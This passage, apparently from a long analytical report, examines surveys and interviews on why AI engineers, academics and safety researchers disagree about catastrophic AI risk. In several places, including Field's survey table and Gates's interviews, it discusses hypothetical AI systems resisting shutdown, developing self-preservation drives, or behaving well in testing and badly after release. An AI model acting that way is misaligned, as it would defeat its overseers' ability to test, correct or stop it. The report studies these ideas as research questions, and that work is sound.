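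Grace replies that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please any particular funder. She adds that it would be strange to spend about $100,000 on payments to make the sample more representative and then bias the survey to suit the funders. AI Impacts has also published the questions and the anonymized answers, which makes crude manipulation hard to hide. But funders can still influence which questions researchers think are worth asking, which is closer to the critics' concern.

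Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He objected that many of them were written from the perspective of people who already believe in existential risk, and that some required respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform humans at everything. The five-outcome question does require that assumption, but the three extinction questions don't, and their mean answers were higher.

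Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, answered the survey and later regretted it, because it asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Most of the questions are vague about this. The one that specified a mechanism, loss of control, got the highest estimates, so vagueness alone probably didn't inflate the others. Grace also notes that half of the respondents considered everyday harms such as misinformation and inequality before the survey mentioned extinction.

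Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, criticized the survey for leaving out the main conferences on AI ethics. This omission limits who counts as an AI researcher in the survey. People who study the harms AI already causes might have given lower estimates for extinction or objected to the question.

Dietterich's other objection is that respondents were guessing and had done no careful risk analysis. Grace largely agrees. She calls the forecasts unreliable and says people should treat them as rough estimates. She defends the survey by arguing that policymakers have to act on somebody's guesses about the future, and that the public had often heard that nobody who works in AI is worried. The contradictory dates for tasks and occupations support Dietterich's objection if the survey is supposed to predict the future. They matter much less if its purpose is to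 find out whether researchers are worried.

Another weakness Grace names is that the extinction questions also cover "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which headlines tend to omit. She can't tell how much of the probability respondents meant for literal extinction, and some of their written comments suggest that they had other disasters in mind. A report that researchers see a 5 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity therefore overstates their answers.

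### What the answers imply about the gap

The survey has no comparison group of theorists, so it covers only one side of the disagreement. It doesn't report separate figures for frontier labs. It also misses most of the engineers who build products on other companies' models, the group most likely to fall into MacKenzie's certainty trough, because few of them publish at NeurIPS.

Many of the researchers the survey reached were both optimistic and worried. About 68 percent thought machines better than humans at every task were more likely to lead to good outcomes than bad ones, but almost half of these optimists gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance. Of those asked, 55 percent said that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. Evidently, a practitioner can think public alarm is ill-informed without thinking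 the danger is negligible.

Practitioners and safety researchers may differ more about priorities than about whether the problem is important. Respondents read a summary of Stuart Russell's argument that a capable machine may pursue exactly the goal it was given, with results nobody wanted. Fifty-four percent called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but only 31 percent thought working on it now was more valuable than working on other problems in AI.

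Respondents who had thought a lot about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave a median extinction estimate of 9 percent, compared with 5 percent for those who had thought little about it. This is consistent with the idea that practitioners are less worried because they are unfamiliar with the arguments. But Grace and colleagues note that people who were already worried may have thought more about the subject as a result, which may also be true in Field's survey.

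More than a thousand published machine learning researchers in this sample put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 percent or higher, even if we assume that every non-respondent would have put it lower. The claim that engineers think the risk is zero is therefore false of this sample. Researchers also saw a risk before 2023. In 2016, when Fortune reported Andrew Ng's remark about overpopulation on Mars, the median respondent to Grace's first survey put the chance at 5 percent.

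## Surveys that compare engineers, academics and safety researchers

Grace's survey covers only people who publish on machine learning, so it can't measure the gap between them and specialists in AI risk. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom put the same questions to both groups between 2012 and 2014. According to *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, respondents from the philosophy of AI and similarly speculative fields put the chance of an existential catastrophe at around 20 percent, while those in ordinary technical research put it at around 7 percent. Theorists were more worried on average even then, but technical researchers also saw a substantial risk.

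### Seven safety researchers and everyone else

Severin Field's 2025 survey is smaller but gives more information about where the groups disagree. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people with papers at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 (about 10 percent) replied. Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Several statements mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Field defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The table gives the average rating in each group.

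| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine learning paradigms can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Some AIs may have a welfare that people should care about | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
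| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Safety researchers disagree with engineers and academics about both control and capability. They think an off switch would not guarantee control. They also lean toward thinking that existing methods can produce AGI, while the other two groups lean against it. An engineer who doubts that AGI is coming and trusts the off switch has two separate reasons not to worry, and would have to give up both to reach a safety researcher's estimate of the risk.

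The groups barely differ on whether advanced AIs will develop a drive for self-preservation. This is surprising because theorists often say practitioners have missed the idea of instrumental convergence, and self-preservation is a central part of it. Many practitioners apparently accept that AIs will develop this drive and still expect people to stay in charge. The industry group also leaned toward the view that future AIs will have no goals of their own, which is hard to reconcile with a drive for self-preservation. Either different people hold the two views, or some respondents think a system can resist shutdown without having goals of its own.

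Engineers showed little sign of resenting safety work, since the industry group was the most inclined to reject the claim that safety work is a waste of time. Across the whole sample, 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that such risks are overstated. Those shares add up to 120 percent, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both. Like many of Grace's respondents, they think the risks are real but exaggerated.

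Field doesn't report how many people each average covers. But every safety average is a whole number divided by seven (11/7 is 1.57, for instance), and every industry average is a whole number divided by 14, so the safety column almost certainly represents seven people and the industry column 14. The seven safety ratings for the off-switch statement add up to nine. The total would be seven if everyone had strongly disagreed, so at least five did and none agreed.

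The survey's samples were not random. If they had been, seven safety researchers would have been enough to detect a gap as large as the 1.7 points between them and academics on whether risks are overstated. That gap would be about three and a half times its standard error, the typical size of a difference due to chance. But most of the seven came from the same Cambridge fellowship as Field, who ran the survey while a fellow there. People on one program tend to read the same papers and talk to one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among seven strangers would be. Safety staff at a frontier lab might answer quite differently.

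The comparison between industry and academia matters more for the proximity effect. If building commercial systems calmed or alarmed people, those two columns should differ, but on most items they are within a third of a point of each other. With only 14 people in industry, the survey could easily miss a half-point difference. The industry group may also combine people who train models with people who only use them, and MacKenzie would expect those two groups to differ. Still, Grace's much larger sample had the same median risk estimate in industry as in academia. The type of employer seems to matter little in both surveys, but specializing in safety matters a lot in Field's.

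### Tools, agents and unfamiliar terms

Field also found that people who thought future AIs would be tools without goals tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that an off switch would work. Field calls this the "controllable tool" view. In the opposing "uncontrollable agent" view, AI resembles a species more than software, drives for self-preservation emerge without anyone designing them, and researchers should worry about catastrophe. The two views also correlate with different policy preferences. Respondents who wanted AGI soon gave the off switch an average rating of 3.4, compared with 1.8 among those who never wanted it built.

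Some of the written comments reflected very different views. Asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one respondent answered "AIs can be turned off if they behave badly". Another wrote, "The current approach does not lead to general AI at all!"

The evidence for two distinct camps is weaker than these labels suggest. Field linked two beliefs in the network whenever their correlation was at least 0.25. At that threshold, one answer accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation in the other, so many people could hold mixed views. Field's clusters are also groups of statements, and statements can cluster even when respondents don't divide into camps. If half the respondents had strongly agreed with a statement and half had strongly disagreed, the standard deviation (a measure of spread) would have been 2. The actual figures run from 1.03 to 1.32, so the answers were much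 less polarized than that.

Before rating the statements, respondents said how well they knew four concepts from AI safety and four from machine learning. The table shows the share who had never heard of each concept or had only heard of it.

| Concept | Never heard of it or only heard of it |
| --- | --- |
| The alignment problem | 33% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising systems more capable than humans) | 58% |
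| Instrumental convergence | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition (having AI pursue what a wiser humanity would want) | 77% |
| Machine learning algorithms | 0% |
| Logistic regression | 2% |
| Markov random fields | 41% |
| Empirical risk minimization | 43% |

Field's abstract states that only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the body of the paper, 21 percent is the share who knew the concept well or fairly well. A further 16 percent must have known a little about it, and some of the remaining 63 percent had at least heard the name.

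People can also know an idea without knowing the term for it. Empirical risk minimization means choosing the model with the smallest average error on the training data, which many machine learning researchers do every working day, yet 43 percent of the sample barely recognized the phrase. Similarly, 51 percent agreed that self-preservation drives will emerge, so at least 14 percent accepted that idea although they had at most heard the term "instrumental convergence."

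Respondents who were more familiar with AI safety concepts tended to be more concerned. Among people who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15 percent thought we can always turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of the rest. The correlation between knowing instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23. But the safety researchers could account for much of this, because they know the terms and are also very worried. If the seven of them scored two points higher than everyone else on the familiarity scale, and the scores had a standard deviation of 1.3, the correlation would be about −0.17 even if familiarity made no difference to anyone outside safety. A fairer test of whether unfamiliarity explains the disagreement would leave the safety researchers out.

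### The one greatest worry

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger survey, which seems at first to show that hardly any AI researchers care about existential risk. The team, at University College London, collected answers in June and July 2024. It emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers to the main preprint archive for computer science, and analyzed completed surveys from 4,260 of them, or 4 percent. The team's stated response rate of 7.6 percent also includes people who started the survey but whose answers were not analyzed.

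About 77 percent of the respondents worked in universities or research organizations. Eighty-seven percent of respondents said that AI's benefits outweighed or equaled its risks, and 9 percent said that the risks were greater. In a 2023 survey of the British public, the figures were 57 and 28 percent.

The team also asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted 3,718 written answers into 51 categories. Malicious use was the most common worry (10.6 percent), followed by misuse (9.9 percent), misinformation (8.8 percent) and lost jobs (7.1 percent). Only 3.4 percent, or about 126 people, named existential risk. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers see AI as "normal technology", in Narayanan and Kapoor's phrase. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, a Responsible AI UK commentary by a member of the team, answers its title question with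 "Our survey suggests not".

The survey doesn't support that answer, because people's greatest worry doesn't show how likely they think other risks are. Suppose 1,000 researchers all put the risk of extinction at 5 percent and are nearly certain that AI will flood the internet with misinformation. If they all named misinformation as their greatest worry, none would name extinction, but their median estimate of extinction risk would still be 5 percent. Now suppose 34 of the 1,000 think extinction is almost certain and name it, while the other 966 think it impossible. The share naming extinction would match the London result of 3.4 percent, but the median estimate would be zero. The London result is therefore compatible with the 5 percent median in Grace's survey, and with almost any other median.

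When researchers in the survey picked AI's likely harms from a list, the use of people's data without consent was among the top three. In the open question about their greatest worry, 1.1 percent named training data and 4.0 percent named privacy. These low percentages don't mean that the other researchers think data misuse isn't a real problem.

The 3.4 percent also depends on how the team drew its categories. The team separately counted worries about alignment and control (4.0 percent), advanced AI (2.0 percent), unspecified safety fears (1.6 percent) and disempowerment (1.0 percent). One answer filed under safety reads, "AGI is approaching but we are not ready in terms of safety." All five categories add up to 12 percent, which would be more than any single worry in the team's list. That is an upper limit, because one answer could fall into up to three categories and some worries about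 control concern present-day systems. But counting only the people who wrote about extinction would be just as misleading.

One advantage of an open question over Grace's is that it doesn't mention extinction, so the respondents who named it already had it in mind. The result is good evidence that most AI researchers weren't preoccupied with existential risk, at least in mid-2024. Safety researchers would presumably answer very differently, and the two groups may differ more in how much they think about the risk than in how likely they think it is.

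The London respondents' main worries varied more with their views about AGI than with their employers. About half agreed that AGI is inevitable. Of those who did, 5 percent named existential risk or alignment as their main worry and 2 percent named hype. Among those who thought AGI was not inevitable, 1 percent named existential risk or alignment and 10 percent named hype. This fits Field's survey, where doubts about capability went along with a lack of concern.

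Researchers at firms were more likely than those elsewhere to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks, which fits the common view that practitioners are less worried. They were also more likely to name hype as their greatest worry (7 percent, against 4 percent in universities). People who see a technology's flaws up close might doubt both those who promote it and those who predict disaster. Incentives explain the first finding more easily than the second, since a company rarely gains when its staff say its product is oversold.

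### Whether distance lent enchantment

O'Donovan and colleagues say their results support Harry Collins's idea that "distance lends enchantment", because the researchers closest to the technology are more uncertain. Tech Brew (2025) quoted the same claim when the first results came out, along with the team's complaint that a few powerful people drown out the range of views among researchers.

The claim rests on the variety of the answers, but varied answers don't show that the respondents were uncertain. Fifty researchers could each name a different worry with complete conviction. Collins's idea is about how certain each person is, so testing it would require measuring that certainty and comparing it with the certainty of people further from the technology. The survey did not include the powerful voices in question as a comparison group, and some of those people run AI companies, which makes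 them hard to describe as distant from the technology.

The public is the only more distant group with comparable answers, and it was less certain than the researchers on one question. Asked whether companies should need permission to train AI on people's work, 25 percent of the British public said they didn't know, compared with 5 percent of the researchers. This doesn't support Collins's claim, but it doesn't weaken it much either, since many members of the public may never have thought about training data.

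Better support comes from a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Luye Bao and colleagues, which O'Donovan and colleagues summarize. The largest group of scientists, 40.9 percent, saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, compared with 21.2 percent of the public. Only 9.5 percent of the scientists were skeptical of AI, compared with 25.3 percent of the public. People closer to the technology seem more likely to see it as both risky and beneficial. That resembles what Collins describes, though someone can be sure that a technology is both useful and dangerous.

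### People who specialize in the risk

In February 2026, the organizers of a private summit on existential risk polled the attendees, who were leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and related fields. Fifty-nine agreed to share their answers publicly. Their median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25 percent, and the mean was 34 percent. The middle half of the answers ranged from 14 to 50 percent, and the lowest was 5 percent, the same as the median in Grace's survey.

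The medians of the two groups differ by a factor of five, but the summit's mean was only a little over twice the mean of 14.4 percent that machine learning authors gave when Grace asked about the next 100 years. Selection alone could produce a gap of this size, since a summit that drew its guests from the most worried quarter of Grace's respondents would get similar answers.

The attendees also disagreed about what they were estimating. One put the chance of extinction below 10 percent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that such a future might not be bad. Among these safety leaders, as among practitioners, a high estimate of the danger did not always mean wanting more work on runaway AI. The group leaned slightly toward spending less of the community's resources on misaligned AI takeover, and 43 of the 59 wanted more spent on the danger that people would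 use AI to seize power.

Researchers at the University of Queensland and MIT surveyed a larger group of risk specialists in a Delphi study, in which experts typically give estimates, see how the group answered and then revise. The University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) describes the survey, which asked 272 AI risk experts from industry, academia, government and the community about 24 categories of risk. The experts judged five categories more than 10 percent likely to cause catastrophic outcomes even if the world adopts pragmatic safeguards over the next five years.

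A catastrophe in the Delphi study can fall far short of ending humanity, so this result isn't directly comparable to Grace's median of 5 percent, though it sounds far more alarming. MIT Sloan's examples include using AI to hack systems, design bioweapons or deploy autonomous weapons. Someone could consistently expect a disaster of that kind within five years and put the chance of extinction below 1 percent. Neil Thompson, who directs the MIT group, said that the nuclear power and aviation industries would consider risks this high intolerable. His comparison is reasonable as a description of what societies usually accept. But engineers in those industries can check their estimates against decades of accidents, while the AI figures are expert judgments about events with little or no record.

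### Doubts about current methods, and the wish to slow down

If practitioners are calm partly because they doubt that current methods lead to AGI, their views should change as those methods improve. That doubt was widespread until recently. In a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, published in 2025 and cited by O'Donovan and colleagues, 76 percent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. In Field's sample, only 27 percent agreed that existing paradigms could produce AGI. AI has improved greatly since both surveys, so neither is a reliable guide to what practitioners think now.

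Members of the association were skeptical about AGI but evidently still cautious about pursuing it. Given a choice, 77 percent put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly.

Opinions on the pace of development point the same way. In Grace's 2023 survey, according to The Decoder, 27 percent of researchers were content with the current pace, and 15.6 percent wanted it "much faster", three times as many as wanted it "much slower". In mid-2024, according to Tech Brew, about four in ten of the London respondents opposed developing AI as fast as possible, while 29 percent were in favor. In the November 2026 survey that Sandle reported, a majority favored slowing or stopping frontier development, which looks like a further step in the same direction.

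Sandle takes this as a sign that unease has spread beyond safety campaigners, though Grace's survey had already found it well beyond them in 2023. Unease has plausibly grown since then, but differences between the three questions could explain much of the apparent increase. Someone who is happy with the present pace can oppose going "as fast as possible" without wanting anyone to slow down. The 2026 result also combines slowing with stopping, two very different policies, and concerns only frontier development. Most AI researchers work outside the frontier labs, so they could support a slowdown there without affecting their own work.

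Because the surveys below differ in both population and question, the rows can't be read as a trend.

| Population | Date | Question | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Philosophers of AI and technical researchers (Müller and Bostrom) | 2012–2014 | Chance of an existential catastrophe from AI | About 20% and about 7% |
| 111 academics, industry staff and safety researchers (Field) | Published 2025 | Are catastrophic risks overstated? (1 to 5) | Safety 1.57, academic 3.27, industry 3.57 |
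| 4,260 authors of AI papers (O'Donovan and colleagues) | June–July 2024 | Greatest single worry about AI | 3.4% named existential risk |
| The same 4,260 authors | June–July 2024 | Balance of benefits and risks | 87% said benefits outweigh or balance risks |
| 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence | Published 2025 | Will scaling up current approaches produce AGI? | 76% said unlikely or very unlikely |
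| 59 AI safety leaders | February 2026 | Chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| 272 AI risk experts (University of Queensland) | Published June 2026 | Chance of catastrophic outcomes in 24 risk categories, with pragmatic safeguards | Above 10% in five categories |
| AI researchers (Sandle) | Reported November 2026 | Preferred course for frontier development | More than half favored slowing or stopping |

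## Interviews inside AI companies and universities

Surveys seldom show how people formed their views on AI risk. In August and September 2025, Severin Field, Raymond Douglas and David Krueger invited 182 people to be interviewed about theirs and spoke with 25. Seven of the 25 worked at frontier labs, four used to, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits. Many of them offered reasons for the disagreement between researchers at AI companies and those at universities.

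The interviews covered one risk, the automation of AI research, which could set off the "explosion" that Good described. Twenty of the 25 participants called it one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most thought it would make every other AI risk worse by speeding up progress, and most feared that people would be unable to keep up. The 20 must include at least four of the nine academics.

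### A clear path or major obstacles

The groups disagreed more about whether AI can get that far. Lab staff mostly saw a clear path through steady improvements. Academics were more divided, and several saw obstacles that only a conceptual breakthrough could remove.

One lab researcher relied on measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests how long a task AI models can complete. The length had been doubling about every four months, and the researcher thought 40-hour tasks might be five doublings away. At that pace, models would be able to complete them in about 20 months, in spring 2027. A PhD student at Stanford doubted that language models could come up with ideas that change a field, partly because nobody can reliably recognize such ideas in advance. But the student expected AI to find much more efficient ways of pretraining models within a year or two.

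Fifteen participants, including both optimists and skeptics about automation, distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying out experiments. They often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. Much of the disagreement about the path to automation may therefore depend on how hard it is to automate good research judgment, which is a narrower question than whether AI is dangerous.

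The participants who expressed little concern were largely academics. In these interviews, people closer to the most advanced systems tended to be more concerned, contrary to the usual story of calm engineers and worried outsiders. The interview questions did not cover the probability of catastrophe, so the result applies to concern about automated research, not to risk estimates in general.

The surveys by Grace and Field found little difference between industry and academia, but neither separated frontier labs from other companies. In the interviews, the five people from nonprofits and other companies mostly saw major obstacles, as several academics did. The sample is very small, but their answers suggest that the divide is between frontier labs and everyone else. The interviewees from frontier labs were the ones who saw a clear path, although MacKenzie's certainty trough would predict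 more doubt among the people who build the technology.

### The reasons participants gave

Participants explained the split in several ways, and each reason fits at least one of the general explanations for the gap.

| Reason | Who gave it | Explanation it fits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lab staff have seen for themselves how fast AI improves | Lab staff | Proximity effect |
| Lab leaders raise the subject and encourage discussion | Lab staff | Familiarity with the arguments |
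| Decades of failed promises have made academics wary | Academics | Reference classes |
| Academics gain respect by criticizing | A professor | Incentives |
| Academics who talk about an intelligence explosion may look like cranks | One participant | Incentives |
| "Deep believers" leave universities for labs | Lab staff | Selection effect |
| Investors reward labs for large claims | More skeptical participants | Incentives |

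The first reason most directly supports a proximity effect. One participant described lab staff remembering what models could do two and four years earlier, and the arguments that progress would stop, which "just turned out to be false". But outsiders could have followed most of this record too, because labs release their models. Working at a lab may make the trend more vivid without revealing much secret information. Some lab employees say they have little more access to models than academics do, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. If those employees are as worried as colleagues with full access, early access is probably not the cause.

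The academics are wary because they remember earlier waves of enthusiasm, in which they saw promoters lose arguments. Someone who joined a lab in 2021 is also extrapolating from experience, but from a shorter period in which they have mostly seen skeptics lose.

All the participants at frontier companies said that they and their colleagues regularly discussed AI improving itself, whereas the PhD student from Stanford thought most AI researchers never considered the problem. This fits the idea that academics are less worried because they know the arguments less well. But employees also have a reason to take a subject seriously when their bosses keep raising it. People who discuss it every week also tend to reach similar views, so the seven lab researchers' opinions are not independent of one another.

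Fear of ridicule would explain why academics keep quiet better than it would explain what they believe. Field promised participants anonymity, and many academics still expressed doubts. Unless they distrusted the promise, those doubts were probably sincere. Ridicule could still matter indirectly, by discouraging people from studying the subject.

"Deep believers" moving to labs could produce the whole pattern without anyone changing their mind, as in the earlier model of career selection. The four former lab researchers might have helped to test this, since they had been close to the technology and then left, but their views were mixed. That could mean that the effect of working at a lab fades, or that people with doubts are more likely to leave.

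A professor from China said that Chinese AI companies are "very application oriented" and want to make money, and that people there mostly doubt an intelligence explosion is possible. If that is right, building advanced models is not enough to make people worry about them, and Silicon Valley's culture must explain some of the concern. This is one person's impression of a large industry, though participants with experience of Germany and the United Kingdom described similar skepticism there.

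People are often wrong about why they hold their beliefs, and these participants tended to explain their opponents' views less generously than their own. Lab staff credited their own views to experience and the academics' views to culture, while skeptics pointed to the labs' investors. A reason deserves more weight when it is awkward for the person giving it, as when lab staff said that believers select themselves into labs. The professor who complained that academia rewards criticism was criticizing the other side, since this professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student.

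Field's recruitment method also limits what can be concluded from the interviews. MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, funded the project, and Field asked participants to recommend others. People who think AI safety is nonsense were probably less likely to be recommended or to accept, so the 20 out of 25 can't be generalized to all AI researchers. The contrast between labs and universities is a little more reliable, because both groups were subject to the same bias.

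Field alone devised the categories for the answers, and used a language model to help place participants in some of them. Nobody measured whether a second person would have sorted the answers the same way. One group had seven people and the other had nine, so reclassifying two or three people could noticeably weaken the contrast between them.

### What researchers said in 2022

Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, conducted an earlier set of interviews with 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Gates chose 92 of them at random from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, and found the other five through recommendations. About two-thirds worked only in academia. Gates later said the invitation offered payment for an academic study and did not mention AI safety, so it was less likely than Field's recruitment to attract people who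 were already worried.

About three-quarters of the researchers said at some point that AI general enough to do every human job would eventually exist. Only about a third of those, some 23 people, thought it might arrive within 50 years. None of the natural language processing researchers, whose field produced ChatGPT later that year, were in that group, although Gates separately counted people who gave a very wide range of dates. Working close to language models evidently did not make these researchers expect rapid progress. By 2025, most of the lab staff whom Field interviewed saw a clear path to automating their own work. The technology had improved enormously in between, and frontier labs are unusual workplaces, so both may have contributed to the difference in views.

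Gates also tested two arguments from AI safety. The first was that highly intelligent systems will not pursue exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Gates illustrated it with an AI chief executive told to maximize profit without exploiting people or running out of money. The second was that such systems will have an incentive to stop people from shutting them down, which is part of instrumental convergence.

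Opinion was divided on both. Of the 95 people who responded to the first argument, 55 called it valid at some point and 58 called it invalid at some point. At least 18 must therefore have said both, so a single answer to a survey question would have hidden a good deal of wavering. The same objections kept coming up:

- Developers will solve these problems in the normal course of building AI.
- People will test the systems and catch dangerous behavior before release.
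- Nobody would design a system with a goal that led to such behavior.
- Humans are also imperfectly aligned with one another, and society copes.
- Human or AI supervisors would stop a system that resisted being shut down.

Most of these replies treat AI as another engineering product, which people improve through testing and correction. A safety researcher would answer that a sufficiently capable system might behave well during tests and badly afterwards. The two sides disagree here about whether ordinary engineering will still work on such systems. A researcher can expect AI to become very powerful and still think ordinary engineering will work on it.

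Three-quarters of the researchers had heard of AI safety, but only 41 percent had heard of AI alignment. Having heard of alignment made little difference to how they received the argument. Of the roughly 57 people who had not heard of it, 30 (53 percent) called the first argument valid, compared with about 25 of the 40 (63 percent) who had. With groups this small, the gap could easily be due to chance. Unfamiliarity may explain why many researchers had not worried about the problem before, but nearly half of those new to alignment did not accept the argument once they heard it.

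Five or six months later, 51 percent of the researchers whom Gates contacted again said that the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 percent said it had led them to do something new at work. These figures are probably somewhat high, because there was no comparison group and people may exaggerate the effect of a conversation when the interviewer is the one asking. The analysis is also weaker because Gates sometimes skipped questions that seemed likely to frustrate a skeptic, and because one person sorted most of the answers. But outsiders can check much of that sorting, because 83 of the researchers agreed to share anonymized transcripts, according to the project's website, *Interviews*.

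In a follow-up, *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling* (Gates and Burns, 2022), 28 researchers who had published machine learning papers rated written and recorded introductions to AI safety. They preferred technical pieces by machine learning researchers, and often complained that the others were philosophical, speculative or short of empirical evidence. Carlsmith's six-step argument came last, although Gates and Burns note that it is popular among effective altruists.

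These ratings measure how much people liked and agreed with the material and how informative they found it, not whether it changed their minds. Readers of the results pointed out that the favorite, a series of blog posts, hardly discussed catastrophe. Researchers may have preferred it because they had to accept less to agree with it. They may also have trusted its author more because he belonged to their field. Giving different readers the same text under different authors' names would separate the effect of the author's standing from that of the argument.

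### The safety community as a culture

Academics also distrusted the people making the arguments. Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently, most academics regarded alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, compared their suspicion to the feeling that someone is "trying to recruit you to their religion".

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) argues that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and longtermism (the view that the far future should weigh heavily in today's decisions) have merged into one community. It examines the community's epistemic culture, the shared habits and values by which a group decides what it knows, and traces how members spread and reinforce their ideas through online forums, career advice, AI forecasting, safety research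 and prize competitions.

The study opens with an imagined computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and follows debates on the forums. The student chooses a career in reducing AI risk, then takes a job building language models at a tech company. A survey would count this person as a practitioner, even though they were worried about AI risk before they took the job.

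Money helps hold the community together. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that the research began in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was funding the field heavily. Some computer science professors took grants from his foundation to avoid teaching for a semester, without looking into the ideas behind the money. On Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, she said members share a reading list, post research on forums without peer review, and build quickly on one another's work because they consider it urgent.

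Shared books and funders, like self-selection, don't show that a group is wrong. Ahmed is also not a neutral observer. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, she said that work on AGI receives far more funding than work on the everyday harms AI already causes, and that experts on AI's social effects should be consulted at least as readily as technical experts. Her paper on another group's insularity appeared in a special issue on power in the AI industry, and the issue's contributors reviewed one another's work, which was a fairly lenient test.

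The safety community is also less uniform than an outsider might expect. In 17 interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), safety experts were asked to set aside other people's opinions and answer from their own understanding, and they were quite divided.

Alignment researchers seem to have weak habits of checking results. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten alignment papers and found that nine discussed their limitations seriously, but none cited an independent check of its main claim. The sample is small, and Navaie did not examine ordinary machine learning papers in the same way, so the result can't show that alignment research is worse than ordinary machine learning research.

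Each culture has its own way of keeping arguments from reaching the others. Krueger has written that safety researchers outside universities often skip the main machine learning conferences because everyone they want to talk to already works with them. Their papers then never reach many of the academics who say they have seen no evidence. Labs screen what their staff publish, and a former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that claims about how good AI will be faced a much lower bar than claims about its downsides. Academics who judge the labs by their papers may therefore see less worry than there is inside. (Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is also one of the largest funders of AI safety.)

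The history of the labs makes the link between closeness to the technology and concern about it harder to interpret. Émile Torres, a philosopher and former member of this movement who is now a fierce critic of it, told Hendrix that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all grew out of it. Torres said that DeepMind co-founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg started the company because they already believed superintelligence would bring either utopia or disaster. If so, some of the concern inside frontier labs is older than the technology their staff now work with.

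## Forecasting tournaments and the choice of reference class

Some founders feared superintelligence before anyone had built a useful language model, so their fear must have come from arguments and comparisons with other cases rather than from their products. People who dismissed that fear also relied on arguments and comparisons. Forecasters usually start such a comparison with a base rate, the share of similar past cases in which an event happened. To estimate whether a new restaurant will close within a year, for example, they can look up how many earlier ones did. But people disagree about which past cases are similar to advanced AI.

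### One event in several classes

Advanced AI belongs to several reference classes at once, and their records differ enormously.

| Reference class | What happened in past cases | Weak point of the comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New technologies | Many accidents, no human extinction | Earlier technologies did not make plans |
| Predictions of doom | Every dated prediction of human extinction has failed so far | If one had come true, nobody would be here to count it |
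| Software faults | Constant, sometimes expensive, usually repaired afterward | Repair requires people who are still in charge |
| A more capable group meeting a less capable one | Often conquest, displacement or extinction for the weaker side | The weaker side did not design the stronger one |

AI is both a new technology and software, so more facts about it won't settle which comparison is right. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Narayanan and Kapoor mainly compare AI to past technologies, while many of the theorists they disagree with compare its arrival to encounters between unequal groups.

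A forecaster who sees merit in two reference classes can take a weighted average of the probabilities they imply. Suppose one class implies a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe and the other implies 30 percent. If *w* is the weight on the second class, the estimate is (1 − *w*) × 0.1% + *w* × 30%. A weight of 1 percent gives about 0.4 percent, and a weight of 50 percent gives about 15 percent. Two people who agree on every fact about AI and on what each class implies can therefore reach estimates that differ almost fortyfold because they weight the classes differently.

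Even the calmer of these two people gets three-quarters of their estimate from a reference class to which they give only 1 percent weight. Whether they put the risk from ordinary technologies at 0.1 or 0.01 percent would hardly change their answer, but raising that weight from 1 to 2 percent would nearly double it.

New evidence can bring the two people closer by one measure and move them further apart by another. Suppose both see evidence that is ten times as likely if the alarming comparison is the right one. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, the weight on that comparison rises from 1 to about 9 percent for one person and from 50 to about 91 percent for the other. Their estimates become 2.8 and 27 percent. The ratio between the estimates drops from 38 to 10, but the gap grows from 15 to 24 percentage points.

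### The 2022 tournament

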